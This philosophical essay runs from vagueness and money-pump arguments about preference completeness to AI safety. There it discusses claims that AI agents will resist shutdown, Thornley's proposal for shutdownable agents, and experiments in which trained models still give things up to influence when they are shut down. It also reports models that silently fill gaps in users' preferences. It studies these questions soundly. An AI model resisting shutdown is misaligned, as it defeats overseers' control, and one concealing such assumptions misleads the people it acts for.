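Gustafsson's objection takes borderline statements to be neither true nor false. Epistemicists about vagueness disagree. They think there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, although nobody could find out what it is. On this view, there is also one exact salary at which law is as good as the clarinet, and law is worse at any lower salary and better at any higher one. The argument denies that either career is better and that the small raise makes law better, and at least one of these denials is then false. We believe both because we mistake our ignorance of the ranking for the absence of a ranking. The small-improvement argument therefore fails, but no comparison is indeterminate in Gustafsson's sense. The epistemicist also avoids saying that "P or Q" can be true when neither P nor Q is.

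Epistemicism does not by itself guarantee that the careers are comparable. They might be incomparable across a range of salaries with sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. But if some salary in that range made the careers equally good, any higher salary would make law better and any lower one would make it worse, so there would be no such range. We could therefore be sure that the careers are not equally good at any salary in the range. This is awkward, because it often seems that we can't be sure even of that.

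Another difficulty is that if vague words have exact boundaries, there is an exact point at which a career becomes good. Suppose that law is just above this point and the clarinet just below it. A good career is surely better than one that is not good, so law is better, even though the comparison looked like a hard case. If this argument works, it also counts against parity. But it assumes that whatever is good is better than whatever is not, and some theories allow exceptions. For example, Gustafsson has defended a view in population ethics on which some good lives are not better than certain lives that are neither good, bad nor neutral.

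Chang objects to epistemicism because she finds it hard to believe that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar makes a career better, and that we are merely not clever enough to discover it. In *Hard Choices* she adds that we often have enough certainty to act without having knowledge. Someone on the way to work may be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. Similarly, a person can be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. An epistemicist has to say that this confidence is misplaced, which is especially hard to accept when, for example, the question is which of two pains feels worse to the person judging.

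However, the other views also have sharp boundaries. If the admissible weights on security run from exactly 0.4 to exactly 0.6, there is an exact salary at which law becomes determinately better. Likewise, if the careers are on a par, there seems to be an exact salary at which they stop being on a par. Defenders of these views can say that these boundaries are vague, but they then have to explain that further vagueness.

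### Objections that do not rely on vagueness

Gustafsson had already criticised the small-improvement argument on other grounds. In 2010 he and Nicolas Espinoza considered the version about rational preference and argued that its two main premises conflict, so we should not accept both. An argument can fail in this way even if there is some reason to accept each premise. For example, if one witness says a suspect was in Leeds and another says he was in York at the same hour, we have some reason to believe each witness but no reason to believe both.

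Erik Carlson replied to Gustafsson and Espinoza in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), arguing that modifying one of the premises can avoid the conflict. Even if he is right, this does not answer the 2013 objection, because premises that no longer conflict may still be indeterminate.

Raleigh's reversed argument, from completeness to a failure of transitivity, is not a reply to Gustafsson either. Raleigh thinks transitivity is probably the safer of the two principles, but bases this only on a weak intuition and shows how much is open to dispute. Money-pump arguments for transitivity are controversial, and its critics have proposed many counterexamples, some built from long series of small steps. Larry Temkin has suggested that value may be "essentially comparative", so that how good something is depends on what one compares it with. This would make failures of transitivity less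 mysterious.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue for completeness on linguistic grounds, whereas Broome argued in 2004 that the linguistic evidence supports transitivity but not completeness. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Asking which axiom formal theories need cannot settle the matter. As Raleigh notes, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory allows intransitive preferences, and van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2021) have developed a theory of revealed preference without completeness.

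Defenders of the argument may not be able to appeal to ordinary judgments to support transitivity. Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter (2016) asked people to compare the options in hard cases. *Hard Choices* cites this work as evidence that people make the judgments the small-improvement argument relies on. But according to Raleigh, it also suggests that a significant majority would violate transitivity. Someone who does so in these cases treats two options as equally good but does not think that a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other. Defenders cannot easily rely on people's judgments for the premises about the careers and then dismiss the same people's judgments when they conflict with transitivity.

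## What indeterminacy means for the completeness axiom and for arguments about AI

Whether hard choices involve gaps or indeterminacy matters little unless the two lead to different decisions. Broome once thought that the difference matters little in practice, although his later example of the student in occupied France depends on it. In 2016 Gustafsson argued that the difference is crucial for the standard money-pump argument that rational preferences are transitive. In his view, the argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate.

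### Pumping indeterminate preferences

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, an exploiter can trade them from a to c, from c to b and from b back to a, collecting a small fee each time. If they instead prefer a to b and b to c but have a gap between a and c, their preferences still violate transitivity, since a is not at least as preferred as c. But they need not pay to trade a for c, so the pump stops there.

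Completeness rules out the gap but still allows indeterminacy, and one might expect indeterminacy to stop the pump as well. Suppose that the person's preferences have two sharpenings, with the cycle running in opposite directions:

- a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a
- c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c

Whichever two outcomes the exploiter picks, it is indeterminate which one the person prefers. But the exploiter can use lotteries instead. With three equally likely states of the world, there are six lotteries, one for each way of assigning a, b and c to the states. One of them, (a, b, c), gives a in the first state, b in the second and c in the third. On the first sharpening, (c, a, b) dominates it by giving a preferred outcome in every state, and on the second, (b, c, a) does. Each of the other five lotteries is also dominated by another lottery on each sharpening.

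So there is no particular lottery that the person determinately prefers to the one they hold, but it is determinate that they prefer one of the others. If the exploiter offers to swap any lottery for any other at a small enough fee, keeping the current one is a mistake on every sharpening. There are only six lotteries, so after at most six swaps the person will hold one they have already had and will be poorer. If there is instead a gap between a and c, (c, a, b) is not preferable to (a, b, c) in the first state, so the person can keep what they have.

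This version assumes that the person considers each offer in isolation, but someone who foresaw the whole series might refuse the first offer. It also works only if the preferences are intransitive on every sharpening. Still, it shows why a defender of transitivity needs completeness first.

### Two pumps for completeness

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson therefore defends completeness before transitivity. Let A again be the law career and B the clarinet career, and let each minus sign mark a small pay cut. The agent has a gap between A and B that remains after these cuts. In what Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump, which goes back to Chang, the agent starts with A and can keep it or move on to a choice between A− and B. Moving on seems acceptable, since the agent has no preference between A and B. Taking A− then seems acceptable too, since the agent has no preference between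 A− and B. But an agent that does both ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

The agent could avoid this loss by keeping A from the start or by moving on and choosing B. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would keep A. Moving on and then taking A− is an irrational sequence, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. The second can't be, because A is no longer available by then and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so the first must be. Whether the first choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will do later, so moving on is irrational even if the agent would go on to choose B.

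This precaution protects the agent from the first pump but makes it vulnerable to another, the Precaution Money Pump. Here the agent gets four offers, and keeps A if it turns them all down:

1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A−−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Take B−, or keep A.

An agent that looks ahead reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer, it might choose either option, since it has a gap between B− and A. If it goes on at the third offer, it might end up with B−, which is worse than B, and it can't get anything it prefers to B. So it would take B. The second offer is then in effect a choice between A−− and B, and the agent might choose either. If it goes on at the first offer, it might end up with A−−, which is worse than A−, and it can't get anything it prefers to A−. So it takes A−, paying for something it could have kept for free.

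The argument needs several assumptions. One is that if a gap between two options remains when one is made worse, it also remains when the other is made worse by some amount. Another is that if certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if nobody ever makes the offers. The most contested assumption is what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, that the rationality of a choice depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. Without it, one could say that taking A− in the first pump is irrational because the agent has already passed up A.

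The precautionary step is also open to doubt. If I have a gap between law and the clarinet, I may well have a gap between the clarinet and a gamble that gives me either law or a slightly worse-paid clarinet career. Gaps differ in this way from ties, which a small risk of the pay cut would break. Gustafsson can reply that the argument for precaution assumes nothing about how likely the agent thinks the bad outcome is. That is true, but the argument then depends entirely on separability and on the claim that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice.

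### Coherence arguments about AI

Writers on AI safety have used similar reasoning, known as coherence arguments, to predict that advanced AI agents will act as expected-utility maximizers. They argue that the agents would otherwise pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Some of these writers infer from this that such agents will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

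The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that the "coherence theorems" these writers cite do not exist. By John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness, but the theorem does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. That leaves money-pump arguments, whose premises can be disputed. Some commentators replied that informal statements of theorems often leave out assumptions and that the objection is partly about words. They may be right, but the assumption left out here, completeness, is the one in dispute.

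Thornley also proposes that agents with gaps can avoid being pumped by following a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one they previously turned down. In the first pump, an agent that has passed up A will not take A−, so it gets B. In the Precaution pump, an agent that has declined A− will not take A−−, and an agent that has declined B will not take B−, so it ends up with B or A. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead, the policy never requires it to act against a preference, because it would not have gone on if everything it could reach by doing so were worse than what it was turning down.

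Sticking to a plan in this way is a form of resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. Thornley's policy comes closest to the "Conservative Approach", on which agents follow their plan as long as they don't prefer to deviate. Gustafsson accepts that this would block the Precaution pump if rationality required it, but he doesn't think it does. The only reason against taking B− was that B was available and better. By the fourth offer B is gone, and having passed it up is a sunk cost that shouldn't count against taking B−.

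This has some force as a point about rationality. But Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while coherence arguments are meant to predict what AI agents will do. An engineer who wants an agent to keep to a plan only needs to be able to train it to do so, and doesn't need to show that abandoning the plan would be irrational.

A stronger defence of completeness, also raised on AI safety forums, is that an agent with gaps would have reason to fill them. Take the earlier model of the two careers, with weights on security from 0.4 to 0.6, and suppose an agent has a gap wherever different weights rank two options differently. It will get one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives 1.2 points of fulfilment for 1 point of security, and the other gives 1.2 points of security for 1 point of fulfilment. Each offer is an improvement at some weights and a loss at others, so the agent may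 decline either. But if it commits in advance to accepting whichever it gets, it gains 0.1 points on average at every weight. Thornley's policy doesn't secure this gain, since the agent hasn't turned anything down before the offer arrives. An agent that makes the commitment acts as if it had settled on a weight of one half.

This gives agents a reason to act in some situations as though their preferences were complete. It doesn't show that they will fill every gap in their preferences, because the gain depends on the right mix of offers and on their ability to commit themselves.

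### The Precaution pump on two sharpenings

Gustafsson's argument for completeness does not consider indeterminate preferences, but it is easy to run the Precaution pump on them. Suppose that the agent has no gap between law and the clarinet, and that its preferences instead have two sharpenings:

- **Clarinet first:** B ≻ B− ≻ A ≻ A− ≻ A−−
- **Law first:** A ≻ A− ≻ A−− ≻ B ≻ B−

The agent does not pay on either sharpening. On the clarinet-first sharpening, it would choose B− at the fourth offer, so it takes B at the third. It prefers B to both A−− and A−, so it declines the first two offers and ends up with B. On the law-first sharpening, it would keep A at the fourth offer. It prefers A to everything in the first three offers, so it declines them and ends up with A.

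The agent loses only if it switches sharpenings. For example, it might decline B on a sharpening that puts law first, and then take B− on one that puts the clarinet first. Or it might foresee that it will put law first at the second offer and the clarinet first at the third. It then expects to take A−− at the second offer, so it accepts A− at the first to avoid ending up with A−−. An agent that sticks to one sharpening throughout has no reason to do either.

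Gustafsson's separability principle can stay. On each sharpening, the value of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach, and any sequence that ends in a loss contains a mistake. This also helps with a counterexample that Rabinowicz proposed to the principle that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. The agent is undecided between two rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. It trades A for B, which is an improvement on the first ranking, and then B for A−, which is an improvement on the second. Rabinowicz thinks that neither trade is irrational but the sequence is. Gustafsson replies that a prohibition on the sequence alone could not guide the agent away from it at any particular moment. A simpler reply is available if the two rankings are sharpenings, because the second trade is a mistake on the first ranking and the first trade is a mistake on the second.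 It is then determinate that the agent made a mistake, but indeterminate which trade was the mistake.

So an agent can satisfy completeness and still choose as if it had gaps in its preferences. Completeness protects such an agent less than one might expect. Neither sharpening determines which of the two the agent should stick to, and on the law-first sharpening, an agent that expects to switch may have good reason to pay early. In practice, the agent also needs something like Thornley's policy.

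If the small-improvement argument fails, human hard choices don't show that rational agents may have preferential gaps, so critics of coherence arguments cannot use those choices to refute completeness. But that failure would not support completeness, and it would be even weaker evidence about what training will produce. An AI agent might have gaps whether or not rationality permits them. Or it might have complete but indeterminate preferences. In that case, if each sharpening also satisfies the other axioms, it would be true that the agent maximizes some utility function, but indeterminate which one. This would be enough for a coherence argument's official conclusion, but predicting the agent's behaviour would still require knowing the range of functions.

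### Gaps by design

Thornley wants to use gaps to make AI safer. An agent that has complete preferences and satisfies a few other conditions will rarely lack a preference about when it is shut down. Even if it were indifferent between a short and a long run, any small improvement to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is roughly the course of an agent's life until shutdown. The agent should have a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, and no improvement to either one should create a preference. In effect, Thornley wants to build an agent for which the premises of the small-improvement argument are true. He proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads the agent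 to maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths, and argues that such an agent would be useful and would not resist shutdown.

Replacing gaps in an agent's preferences with indeterminacy would not by itself keep the agent from interfering with shutdown. Suppose that on one sharpening of its preferences every long trajectory is preferable to every short one, and on another the reverse. On the first, the agent should use resources to prevent shutdown, and on the second it should use them to bring shutdown about. It is safe only if it does neither unless doing so is determinately better. An agent that follows this rule treats an indeterminate comparison just as it would treat a gap, and the rule is what keeps it from interfering. An agent that picked a sharpening and acted on it could be dangerous about as often as it picked the first one.

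This possibility is easy to miss because of how this research defines a lack of preference. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) say that an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them stochastically. An agent that picks a sharpening at random before each run also chooses stochastically, even though it has a definite preference about shutdown within each run.

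They trained agents in small gridworlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the experiments. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same gridworld. Here i is the number of the current run, k the number of available lengths, a the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as now, and m the most it could collect in a run of that length. If the agent has chosen a length more often than its equal share, the exponent is positive and the reward shrinks. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to randomize evenly between lengths and then collect as much as it can.

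In gridworlds they had not seen in training, the agents scored about 0.75 on both neutrality (how evenly they randomized) and usefulness (the share of available coins they collected, given the length of the run). A language model trained on written versions of the task scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness.

These scores are consistent with a gap, but also with a random choice of sharpening. A better test is whether an agent will give something up to influence when it is shut down. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes such a test, on a kind of task not covered in training. Training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. These are considerable reductions, but an agent with the gaps that Thornley wants would not give up anything to influence shutdown. So near-perfect scores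 for random choice do not establish that a model has these gaps.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that even successful training would sacrifice too much usefulness. A neutral agent randomizes between a short run and a long one no matter how many more coins it could collect in the long one. It still counts as fully useful because the usefulness score compares it only with other ways of using the same amount of time. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of "useful", but an agent that maximized it would prefer longer runs. Thorstad also doubts that agents would be as hard to shut down as Thornley assumes, since an agent that cares about human preferences would take an urgent request as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous. If that is right, the loss of usefulness may not be justified. But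 Thornley intends his proposal for cases in which training has failed to make agents care about human preferences.

### Several rankings in one language model

Language models that nobody has trained to have gaps don't always choose according to a single ranking either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items from lists of 50, varying the wording and order. The models often chose in cycles. When gpt-oss-20b had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all the cases tested, random noise around a single ranking could not explain the cycles, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. On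 these moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

These rankings look a lot like sharpenings, and a model that draws a new one for each choice is the kind of agent that loses in the Precaution pump. But the models had to choose one item from every pair, so the experiment can't distinguish gaps from indeterminacy, or either from simple inconsistency. It also took several rankings to explain some models' answers about which of two cities has the larger population. That question has a correct answer, so the number of rankings can't by itself be a measure of indeterminate values. One could look for gaps by making an option slightly better or worse and seeing whether the pattern of choices changes, and for indeterminacy by checking whether a model sticks to one ranking over a series of connected choices.

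An AI agent that acts on someone's behalf also has to deal with gaps in that person's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lists of stated preferences and asked questions that the lists sometimes left open. They call this "indeterminacy", which is different from vagueness. When neither of two bundles of goods was better item by item, all four models almost always ranked them anyway, by comparing the best item in each, and seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. They did so even when one bundle had 20 items and the other had one. A model that fills in a person's missing preferences without saying so could make a hard choice look easy. In comparisons of single items, GPT-5.2 tended to make the opposite mistake and called items incomparable when the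 stated preferences implied a ranking. The study tested how models reason about other people's preferences, so it doesn't show whether the models' own preferences are complete.
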